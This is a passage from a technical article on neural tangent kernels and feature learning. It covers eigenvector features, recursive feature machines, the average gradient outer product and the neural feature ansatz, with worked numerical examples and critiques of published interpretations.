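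The post also draws a conclusion about transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a second task from little data. In the NTK limit, training on the first task leaves the kernel unchanged and only replaces the random starting function with the function f₁ the network learned. This helps if the two tasks depend on the inputs in the same way. If both depend on whether an image contains eyes, but in opposite directions, starting from f₁ can hurt.

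One commenter asked whether the argument covers more than a single gradient step, and accepted that it does after reading the proof by Jacot and colleagues. Another cited experiments in which a large random network contained a smaller network that performed as well as a trained one, which might mean that random networks contain car detectors too. But the number of possible subnetworks grows exponentially with the number of units, so choosing one is a powerful form of training, and finding a good one does not show that any single random unit detects cars.

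The most serious objection was that interpretability researchers often study directions instead of single units, and a direction could change a lot even if every unit in it changes very little. The post's author conceded that some directions change by a finite amount, but argued that almost all do not.

### A test with word vectors

Yang and Hu tested the consequences in 2021 with word2vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. As St-Arnaud and colleagues describe it, the network had one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and its hidden activations were the word vectors. Yang and Hu tested the vectors on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man". Vectors from the NTK limit had close to zero accuracy, while those from an infinite-width limit with a different scaling, μP, did much better.

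The failure occurs because the network receives each word as a vector with a single 1, so different words have perpendicular inputs. Their random hidden vectors are then independent, and in a wide layer they are almost perpendicular too. The combination "king" − "man" + "woman" therefore has a cosine of about 0.58 with "king" and with "woman", and about 0 with every word outside the question, including "queen".

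St-Arnaud and colleagues object that this depends on the simple network. With ReLU units and two hidden layers, the hidden vectors of different words are correlated even before training. But this correlation carries no information about the words, because in the infinite-width limit the vectors in the second hidden layer have a cosine of 0.49 for every pair of different words. "King" is as close to "teapot" as to "queen", so any useful relationship has to come from training.

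The experiment is less informative about images or tables of measurements, where the inputs already have a meaningful geometry. A random layer preserves much of that geometry, so similar photographs have similar activations even though no unit has learned anything.

### Small changes that add up

St-Arnaud and colleagues' main reply is that the changes in a layer add up even if the changes in single units vanish. We can check this on the two-point example, with one hidden layer, no penalty and a network whose output starts at zero. The NTK coefficients are a₁ = 0.51 and a₂ = −0.08. Training moves the weight vector of hidden unit j by

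√(2/m) vⱼ Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ,

where vⱼ is the unit's output weight and the sum includes only the training inputs on which the unit was active at the start. The next table shows how the activations at x₁ change.

| Width | Typical change in an active unit | Length of the whole layer's change | Length of the activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0073 | 0.51 | 71 |
| 30,000 | 0.0042 | 0.51 | 122 |
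| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 × √2 ≈ 0.0007 | 0.51 | 707 |

They are right that the layer's total change does not vanish, but it does vanish relative to the length of the activations, falling from 0.7% at a width of 10,000 to 0.07% at a million.

St-Arnaud and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden layers on text. The last hidden layer moved by 4.9 on average at a width of 10,000 and by 10.6 at 30,000. They read this as support for their view, but the largest change in any single unit rose from 0.096 to 0.138, when in theory it should have fallen by a factor of about √3. Either these networks were not close to the infinite-width limit, or they had not reached comparable points in training.

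They prove that the correlation between two inputs, measured as the inner product of the inputs' activations in the last hidden layer, changes during training even as the width goes to infinity. But the change is relatively small. In the two-point example with a width of 10,000, the inner product for x₁ and x₂ starts at about 1,600, and training typically changes it by less than 1, so the cosine between the two activation vectors stays at 0.32 to three decimal places. For the same reason, principal component analysis of the layer would mostly find the structure that was there before training, rather than the learned directions one commenter hoped it would pick out.

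Could a person read anything from the change itself? Each unit's movement depends on its random output weight and on which training inputs it happened to respond to, so looking at the units that moved most would mainly identify those with large output weights. But if we multiply each weight vector's movement by √(2/m) vⱼ and add up the results, the randomness averages out and we get

Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ = (0.51, −0.08).

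This is the vector w that describes the linear part of the NTK predictor. The layer has learned something interpretable about the input features, but we can calculate it from the kernel and the training data without looking inside any network.

### Eigenvectors as features

There is another way to define internal features in a kernel model. The kernel matrix K of the training inputs has eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and without a penalty the prediction splits into one part for each:

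f(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x), with fᵢ(x) = K(x, X)vᵢ (vᵢ·y)/λᵢ.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, treat each fᵢ as a feature of the model. In the two-point example there are two. The first measures how similar an input is to both training points together, and the second measures how much more similar it is to x₁ than to x₂. At x = (0.8, 0.6), they make up the NTK's prediction as follows:

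| Part | Eigenvalue | Contribution to the prediction | Slopes in the two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to both points | 2.32 | 0.55 | 0.43, 0.35 |
| More similar to x₁ than to x₂ | 1.68 | 0.11 | 0.54, −0.54 |
| Sum | | 0.66 | 0.97, −0.19 |

Unlike the attributions, the split shows that the small negative slope in the second coordinate comes from two larger effects that partly cancel.

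Tsilivis and Kempe applied this to infinite-width NTKs for handwritten digits and for images of cars and planes from CIFAR-10. They drew each feature as an image of its gradient with respect to the pixels. For a photograph of a car, the first five images looked similar across seven network architectures. The fourth seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges.

These labels are the researchers' impressions, and most of the features were harder to name. Tsilivis and Kempe measured how well the sign of each feature predicted the class before and after tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the image. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust to these changes. Many others predicted the class well only on unchanged images, and these features looked random to people. Keeping only the robust features did not make the model both accurate and robust.

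They also found that the kernel's gradients matched those of real networks, provided the networks were wide and trained with small steps. Changes to images computed from the kernel alone fooled these networks about as well as changes computed from the networks' own gradients. So for networks of this kind, a picture of the kernel's gradients also represents the network's gradients fairly well.

But these features do not form in response to the task. The eigenvectors depend on the kernel and the training inputs, so they would be the same if we replaced the labels with random ones. The targets affect only the size of each part, through vᵢ·y. In this respect the NTK is no different from classical kernels such as the Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvectors don't depend on the labels either.

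### Eigenvectors after training: modular addition

The empirical NTK of a trained network can have such features, because training changes the kernel. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the kernel's leading eigenvectors match features that researchers can specify independently. The latest version, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers three networks, all outside the lazy regime.

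The first is a network with one hidden layer of 512 units that adds two numbers a and b modulo 29. It trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It fitted these long before its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly from 0% to 100%, a pattern known as grokking. Earlier work had established that such a network solves the task by representing a and b as waves, such as cos(2πka/29) for different frequencies k, and combining them into waves in a + b and a − b.

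After training, the kernel's eigenvalues fell into two clear blocks of 56, followed by a sharp drop. Lin scored the overlap between each block and each family of waves, out of a maximum of 28. The first block scored 27.54 for the waves in a and 0.13 for those in a + b. The second block scored 0.27 for the waves in a and 26.53 for those in a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

The scores are impressive, but they are less specific than the word "wave" suggests, because the 28 waves in a can together produce every function of a that averages to zero. The first block therefore shows that the leading eigenvectors depend on one number at a time. The waves in a + b can likewise produce any function of the correct answer that averages to zero, so finding them in the second block partly shows that the kernel has adapted to its targets. The waves in a − b, which Lin also found in the second block,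 are better evidence of an internal step, since the network does not have to output a − b.

In Lin's results, the first block of the kernel is already visible before training. The network receives a and b as separate groups of 29 inputs, with a single 1 in each, and part of the untrained kernel is zero unless two pairs share a number. During training, the second block's overlap with the waves in a + b starts small and grows fastest around when accuracy begins to jump.

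In the infinite-width NTK, the second block would never separate out. That kernel depends only on how many of the two numbers match between two input pairs. It has one eigenvalue for all 56 dimensions of functions of a or b alone, and another for all 784 dimensions of interactions between them, so it does not distinguish functions of a + b from other interactions. A new pair never matches a training pair in both numbers, so the model's score for any answer is a function of a plus a function of b. No such sum can be high exactly when a + b has the right remainder. A Gaussian kernel with one length scale fails in the same way.

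### From a small transformer to a language model

Lin's second network is a one-layer transformer trained on half of the pairs. Such a network uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random start, so a match is more informative here. Lin analyses a run that used two frequencies, and the maximum score is 4. Lin computed a separate kernel for each group of weights. In the attention and MLP (a block of ordinary hidden units) weights, the top five eigenvectors scored between 3.86 and 3.90 for waves in a added to waves in b. In the final layer, they scored 3.97 for waves in a + b. Random vectors scored at most 0.16.

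However, an appendix shows that the kernel for the final layer contains only the inner products of the activations entering that layer. Its eigenvectors are what principal component analysis would give without first subtracting the mean. For this layer, the match shows that the activations contain the waves, which can be discovered without a tangent kernel.

The third network is Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 18 layers. Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and labelled each by the grammar of the next word, such as noun or past-tense verb. For every layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for one weight matrix and compared them with the top 25 principal components of the activations. Lin used half of the passages to choose the best direction for each label and the other half to test it. The score is the probability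 that a passage with the label ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Label of the next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better than the principal components on 13 of the 14 labels, and by 0.03 on average across all 14. Either of two differences could explain the gain. The kernel includes gradients through the later layers, and it uses activations from inside the MLP, while the principal components come from the activations that the layer passes on. The labels also describe the word the model is about to produce, so they are properties of its output as well as of its internal computation.

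Lin acknowledges that all these results are correlations, and that nobody has yet shown that changing the network along one of these eigenvectors changes its behaviour as expected. An eigenvector that identifies passages before a noun also does not show which input features, here the earlier words, led the model to expect a noun. To find those words, we would have to differentiate the eigenvector's score with respect to the input, as Tsilivis and Kempe did with pixels.

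### Ranking features by eigenvalue

Lin also co-wrote the proposal by Greenspan and colleagues, which would make eigenvectors part of a larger programme. They borrow renormalisation from physics, where a theory of large-scale behaviour can leave out small-scale details because their effects are provably limited. For kernels, the features would be eigenfunctions, and the eigenvalues would rank them by relevance. An analyst would choose a cutoff, describe the model with the features above it, and prove a bound on how much the rest could affect a given behaviour.

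The hard part of this research agenda is the bound. In the two-point example, keeping only the part with the larger eigenvalue changes the prediction modestly, from 0.66 to 0.55. But the slope in the second coordinate changes from −0.19 to +0.35, so the simplified model gets the direction of that feature's influence wrong. The predictive but fragile features that Tsilivis and Kempe found raise the same problem in image classifiers. Because a cutoff that preserves predictions can still change the explanations, explaining input features would also require a bound on how much the slopes change.

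Greenspan and colleagues agree that a network in the NTK limit does not learn representations. They describe it as nearly equivalent to linear regression on many fixed functions. Ranking the eigenfunctions of such a network would organize functions set by the architecture and the data rather than features learned in training.

### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

The obstacle is the fixed kernel rather than the infinite width, since hidden units do change during training in the mean-field limit. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews work showing that the parameterization, the size of the initial weights and the scaling of the learning rate together determine whether an infinitely wide network learns features. The next table illustrates this for a network with one hidden layer of m units, where the sum over the units is multiplied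 by 1/√m in the NTK scaling and by 1/m in the mean-field scaling.

| | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for one hidden unit's weights | Order 1/√m | Order 1/m |
| Learning rate | Constant | Order m |
| Movement of each unit | Order 1/√m | Does not shrink |
| Change in the output | Finite | Finite |
| Tangent kernel during training | Fixed | Changes |

In the mean-field limit, a hidden unit can learn to detect a pattern in the data, however many other units there are. Yang and Hu's word vectors from the μP limit are an example of useful internal features learned by infinitely wide networks.

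The two regimes are not always sharply divided. Greenspan and colleagues describe a theory by Bordelon and Pehlevan in which a single parameter moves an infinitely wide network smoothly from a fixed kernel to a changing one. They also cite work on two-layer linear networks that learn features in some directions and stay lazy in others.

Li and colleagues' review describes a result by Ba and colleagues, who studied a target that depends on the inputs only through one weighted combination, β·x, with the width, the number of inputs and the number of examples all growing in proportion. After a single gradient step on the hidden weights, the leading direction of the weight matrix correlates with β. The correlation is stronger with a larger step and becomes perfect as the number of examples per input grows. An analyst could then use the weights to identify which inputs matter. Recursive feature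 machines, covered in the next section, use a related idea to adapt a kernel.

One drawback of these limits is that, as with the path kernel of Bell and colleagues, there is no formula for the kernel to inspect before training. Another, according to the Alignment Forum post, is that Yang could run experiments only on networks with very few layers or without nonlinearities.

### Do the classes draw together?

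Neural collapse is a measurable sign of feature learning in trained classifiers. If training continues after the network has classified every training example correctly, the activations in the last hidden layer cluster by class. Kothapalli and Tirer (2025), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, asked whether kernels reproduce this clustering. They divided the spread of features within classes by the spread between class averages, so complete collapse gives 0. We can compute this ratio for any kernel because it requires only inner products.

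In one example, four inputs have unit length, with class A at angles of 0° and 30° and class B at 90° and 120°. The measure is 0.14 for the inputs themselves, 0.20 for the NNGP kernel and 0.28 for the NTK, both for a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Neither kernel groups the inputs more tightly by class. They can't do so in general, because they don't depend on the labels. If we moved the 30° input to class B and the 90° input to class A, every similarity would stay the same.

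Kothapalli and Tirer proved that for data from Gaussian distributions, the NTK's features are no more collapsed than those of the NNGP kernel, which describes a network before training. The NTK compares gradients with respect to the weights, not activations in the last hidden layer, so this result alone does not show whether the activations collapse. But in the lazy regime, the cosines between activations stay at the values given by the NNGP kernel, so the activations do not collapse either.

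Kothapalli and Tirer then tried a Gaussian-process kernel that adapts to the training data. Its features were more collapsed than the NNGP kernel's, and it approximated small trained networks reasonably well when a linear boundary could separate the classes. It could fail in higher dimensions when no such boundary existed and the classes differed in size.

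## Kernels that learn which inputs matter

A lazy network cannot adapt its kernel to the task, and neither can a Gaussian kernel with one fixed length scale. Recursive feature machines (RFMs) adapt theirs by learning a matrix that stretches some directions of the input space and shrinks others, and we can inspect the matrix afterwards. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced the method in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), and *Science* published a version of the paper in 2024.

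### The average gradient outer product

The matrix comes from the slopes of a fitted function f. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes in all the input features at x. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives a matrix whose entry (i, j) is the slope in feature i times the slope in feature j. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the average of these matrices over the training inputs:

AGOP = (1/n) Σₘ ∇f(xₘ) ∇f(xₘ)ᵀ.

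Each diagonal entry is the function's mean squared slope along one feature. The top eigenvector is the direction in which the function is steepest on average, and its eigenvalue is the mean squared slope in that direction.

In the two-point example with the Gaussian kernel and a penalty of 0.1, the gradients at the two training points are 0.13 × (1, −1) and 0.38 × (1, −1). The diagonal entries of the AGOP are therefore both 0.079, and the off-diagonal entries are both −0.079. The diagonal ranks the coordinates equally, and the top eigenvector, (1, −1)/√2, also shows that the model responds to the difference between them. The other eigenvalue is zero because two training points differ in only one direction.

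The entries are easy to misread in several ways:

- The diagonal has no sign, so it does not show whether the prediction rises or falls with a feature. An eigenvector shows only whether two features push the prediction the same way, since reversing all its signs gives an equally valid eigenvector.
- Off-diagonal entries do not measure interactions. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform on (−1, 1), the entry is 1 for x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, and 0 for x₁x₂, which is nothing but interaction.
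- Units matter. Recording age in months instead of years divides its diagonal entry by 144.
- Near-duplicates look unimportant. If a model divides a slope of 1 equally between two copies of an input, each copy has a slope of ½ and a diagonal entry of only ¼.

### One round of a recursive feature machine

An RFM puts a matrix M into the kernel's distance. With the Gaussian kernel, this gives

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)).

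The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which treats all inputs alike.
2. Fit a kernel regression with K_M.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function.
4. Replace M with the AGOP, or with a power of it such as the square root, and return to step 2.

Suppose the training inputs are the four corners (±1, ±1), the target is the first coordinate, and there is no penalty. The Gaussian model fits all four targets exactly, but its predictions fall towards zero away from the data. At (1, 3) it predicts 0.12 instead of 1, although the target does not depend on the second coordinate.

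At every corner, the slope in the first coordinate is 0.313. The slope in the second is 0.238 at two corners and −0.238 at the other two. The off-diagonal entries of the AGOP therefore cancel, and its diagonal entries are 0.313² = 0.098 and 0.238² = 0.057. These become the new weights in the distance. Further rounds give:

| Rounds completed | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Prediction at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
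| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.0029 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.000008 | 1.00 |

After one round the two weights still have the same order of magnitude, but after three the model almost ignores the second input. The weight of x₁ swings up and down before settling near 0.41, because a large weight narrows the bumps around the training points, which makes the slopes at those points small and so gives a small weight in the next round. Using the square root of the AGOP reduces these swings, but the weight of x₂ then falls much more slowly, to 0.24, 0.18 and 0.15.

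Radhakrishnan and colleagues mostly used the Laplace kernel, but they note that the method extends to any kernel, including the NTK, by applying it to M^½x instead of x. For the NTK of a network with one hidden layer and no biases, a single round is enough in this example. The targets at x and −x are opposite, so the fitted function is exactly x₁, and the AGOP is 1 for the first coordinate and 0 everywhere else. This is a lucky case, but it shows that the AGOP can identify influential inputs for the NTK, as it does for the Gaussian kernel.

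ARD also rescales the inputs, but it has only one scale per coordinate. M has an entry for every pair of inputs, so it can represent directions that ARD cannot, such as the difference x₁ − x₂. This makes M a larger matrix to interpret, with 5,050 distinct entries for 100 inputs. ARD has an explicit objective for comparing two fits, the marginal likelihood, whereas users of RFMs usually use validation data to choose the best round.

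Some theory now explains why the first round works. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) studies targets that depend on the inputs only through a few weighted combinations of them. The first kernel fit mainly captures the low-degree part of such a target, but the paper proves that the AGOP of this fit already recovers the relevant directions. One update then stretches those directions and leaves the others essentially unchanged. Ghorbani and colleagues had shown earlier that a fixed kernel can perform badly when it cannot give relevant directions more weight.

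### Modular arithmetic with kernel machines

The NTK and the Gaussian kernel with one length scale cannot learn modular addition, as the previous section explained. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) showed that RFMs can. The experiments used Gaussian and quadratic kernels for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. The RFMs fitted the training data exactly in every round. With the quadratic kernel, accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then jumped to 100%.

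The matrix changed gradually while the accuracy stayed the same. By the end, the block that links a to b had a regular pattern. For addition and subtraction, each entry depended only on the sum or the difference of the two numbers modulo 61.

The diagonal of this matrix is useless for explanation because its entries are about the same for all 122 inputs (61 for each number). The top eigenvector is not much more useful, because the matrix has many important directions. For multiplication and division, even the full matrix looks irregular until we order the numbers as successive powers of 2 modulo 61 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 3 and so on). Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so this order turns multiplication into addition and reveals the same pattern. Someone who did not already understand the task would probably have missed the pattern.

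To test whether the pattern matters, Mallinar and colleagues also built matrices with the same regular structure but random values, transformed the inputs with them, and trained an ordinary Gaussian-kernel model. It learned addition and multiplication, and did better than the RFM that had to learn the structure. The pattern is therefore enough to solve the task, and the individual values need no special explanation. This is stronger evidence than Lin's correlations between eigenvectors and known features, because Mallinar and colleagues put the feature into a model and measured the effect.

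However, the learned matrix also depends on which examples are in the training set. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained an RFM with a Gaussian kernel on every addition modulo 61 except the 61 that add a number to itself. The RFM got all 61 wrong. Moving one random pair from the training set to the test set raised test accuracy to 98%.

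The original training set was symmetric, meaning it contained (b, a) whenever it contained (a, b). Removing both members of such a pair preserved the symmetry and did not help. The matrices from symmetric training sets had a different pattern from those that solved the task. An analyst who finds a clear pattern in M should therefore check that it persists under small changes to the training data.

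### Different features for different groups

One matrix for the whole data set can hide that different inputs matter for different cases. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Learning Representations 2026) addresses this by dividing the data. It fits a quick RFM to a sample, takes the top eigenvector of its AGOP, and splits the data at the median along that direction. It repeats this until each group is small enough, typically at most 60,000 examples, and then trains a separate RFM for each group.

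The xRFM paper illustrates the benefit with a function that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single RFM would identify all seven inputs as relevant. xRFM splits on x₀ and finds the three relevant inputs on each side.

A model with an interpretable matrix can also predict accurately. On a benchmark with 31 other methods, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, xRFM had the lowest average error on 100 regression data sets and ranked third on 200 classification data sets.

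The interpretations of real data are less convincing. In a model of taxi tips, pickup location was important in one group of rides and less so in another. The entry linking the fare code to a transit tax was neutral or positive in two groups and negative in a third. Beaglehole and colleagues describe the positive case as "synergistic", but a positive entry shows only that the two features push the prediction in the same direction on average, as they do in the sum x₁ + x₂, where they don't interact.

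For breast cancer, they name the mean number of concave points as the most important feature overall, but the standard error of compactness as the most important in the top eigenvector. The rankings can differ because the diagonal combines all the eigenvectors. They also infer from the eigenvector that benign cells have less uniform compactness than malignant ones. That doesn't follow, because slopes describe how the prediction changes when one measurement changes and the others stay fixed, not how the two groups differ on average.

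A better way to check a reading is to change the inputs and see how the model's predictions change. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with a neural network that detected lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy. Its AGOP gave surprisingly high weight to the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points. Beaglehole and colleagues acknowledge that the AGOP still needs to be compared with established methods such as Shapley values.

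### Does the AGOP overrate fast variation?

Like ARD, the AGOP can overstate the contribution of an input along which the function varies quickly, because its diagonal entries are mean squared slopes. As shown earlier, the entry for the sine √2 sin(πx₂) is 3.3 times the entry for the line √3x₁, although each term contributes half the variance. Taking the square root reduces the ratio to 1.8. More rounds would not correct the imbalance, since any model that fits the function and its slopes well has nearly this AGOP.

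The error is still much smaller than ARD's. For the eight equal-variance effects of Piironen and Vehtari, an accurate model would have these diagonal entries:

| Effect, from slowest to fastest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Diagonal entry of the AGOP | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 9.9 |

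Six of the eight entries lie between 2.5 and 3.5, and only the two fastest effects stand out. In contrast, the ARD ratings were close to zero for four of the inputs.

The AGOP can greatly overstate an input's importance when the function has small, rapid wiggles along that input. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives the example cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂. With n = 10 and both inputs uniform on (−π, π), the first input changes the function by at most 0.1 in either direction and accounts for about 0.15% of the variance. Yet its diagonal entry in the AGOP is 50, compared with 1 for the second input. A smooth kernel fitted to limited data would probably miss such wiggles, but a model that fits noisy targets exactly can introduce wiggles of its own.

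The AGOP can still be a good choice for the kernel's distance, because a fast-varying effect needs a shorter length scale and a larger entry in M provides one. But the same matrix can improve predictions while misstating how much each input contributes. For California house prices, for example, Beaglehole and colleagues found that longitude had the largest diagonal entry and suggested that this reflects the value of living near the coast. Prices may also change unusually fast with longitude, and the AGOP alone cannot separate the two explanations. The variance-based measures described earlier are better for comparing contributions.

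### Do the weights of trained networks follow the AGOP?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also applied the AGOP to neural networks, in a hypothesis they call the neural feature ansatz. It states that training makes WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, proportional to a power of the AGOP calculated with respect to that layer's inputs. If this holds, the first layer amplifies the input directions to which the network's output is most sensitive.

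The experimental support is broad. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks using photographs of faces, it was above 0.97 for the first layer. Mallinar and colleagues used the square root of the AGOP and found correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 in networks trained on modular arithmetic.

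Tansley and colleagues proved the ansatz for networks without nonlinearities, with any number of layers L. If the weight matrices of neighbouring layers start out balanced and training takes very small steps, W₁ᵀW₁ equals the AGOP to the power 1/L throughout training. Without balanced starting weights, the relation still holds in the limit if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

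They also show that it can fail for ReLU networks. The function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) needs only two hidden units, one for each input, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. If the inputs fall equally often in all four quadrants, the AGOP has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere, because each slope is 1 half the time and both are 1 a quarter of the time. No power of that matrix is proportional to the identity, and so none is proportional to WᵀW.

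Yet the usual measures of agreement would barely register the failure. The cosine similarity between the identity and the square root of this AGOP is 0.97. The Pearson correlation, which most of the experiments report, is exactly 1 for these small matrices, because it ignores a constant added to every entry. A high correlation therefore does not show that the matrices are proportional.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an alternative from the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero when training has converged. With weight decay of strength λ, this implies

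WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. They call the right-hand side FACT.

To separate FACT from the ansatz, they trained a network on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with 99.999% of the data at the single point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the target has nonzero slopes only in x₁ and x₂, so these inputs dominate the AGOP, but the network needs its largest weights for x₃x₄. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.07 for the AGOP and 0.994 for FACT. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the AGOP describes a model's behaviour at the data, while the weights also reflect its behaviour elsewhere.

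In more ordinary cases, FACT and the AGOP give similar results. An RFM using FACT averaged 85.2% accuracy on 120 data sets, compared with 85.1% for one using the AGOP and 83.7% for a fixed Laplace kernel. Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that, for kernels that depend on inner products, the two matrices differ only in how they weight pairs of training examples.

The ansatz fails for the lazy networks that the NTK describes. Their first-layer weights hardly move, so WᵀW stays close to a multiple of the identity whatever the task. In the four-corner example, WᵀW gives both inputs equal weight, but the AGOP of the NTK predictor is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. We can therefore find out which inputs such a network uses from the slopes of its output, but not from its weights.

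### Training the tangent kernel itself

An RFM changes a kernel's inputs, but we can also change the kernel's own parameters. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a finite network's weights so that kernel regression with the network's empirical NTK has a low estimated test error. The predictions then come from the kernel, not the network's own output.

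Their estimate, the kernel alignment risk estimator (KARE), simplifies to

KARE = (mean squared training error)/(1 − h)²,

where h is the average amount by which the prediction for a training example rises when its own target rises by 1. A flexible kernel follows every target closely, so its training error is small but h is near 1. For example, a training error of 0.01 gives an estimate of 0.04 if h = 0.5, but 1 if h = 0.9.

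The trained kernel had a lower test error than an ordinarily trained network or that network's NTK on simulated data, images of the digits 7 and 9, and particle physics data. The table gives average accuracies on 121 classification data sets.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| NTK trained with KARE | 85.45% |
| RFM with a Laplace kernel | 85.37% |
| NTK of an ordinarily trained network | 85.13% |
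| Laplace kernel, fixed | 83.76% |
| NTK, fixed | 82.70% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

Schwab and colleagues' method leads the RFM by too little to matter, especially since they report the best test accuracy over a grid of settings, which favours their method. The gap between fixed and adaptive kernels is more informative, since all three adaptive kernels did better than both fixed ones.

Unlike an ARD kernel or an RFM, the trained NTK cannot be read feature by feature, because none of its parameters is the relevance of a single input. It has as many parameters as the network has weights, which is about 770 in the simulations, with 10 inputs and 64 hidden units. For the same inputs, ARD would have 10 length scales and an RFM 55 distinct matrix entries. Schwab and colleagues do not interpret the NTK's parameters.

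We can still explain the fitted function from its gradients. Schwab and colleagues used a smooth activation function, so the kernel has no kinks and the fitted function's AGOP and integrated gradients are well defined. We could also keep the infinite-width NTK fixed and use KARE to choose only a scale for each input, or a matrix M. Schwab and colleagues note that their objective works with any kernel, and the parameters in this version would refer to the inputs.
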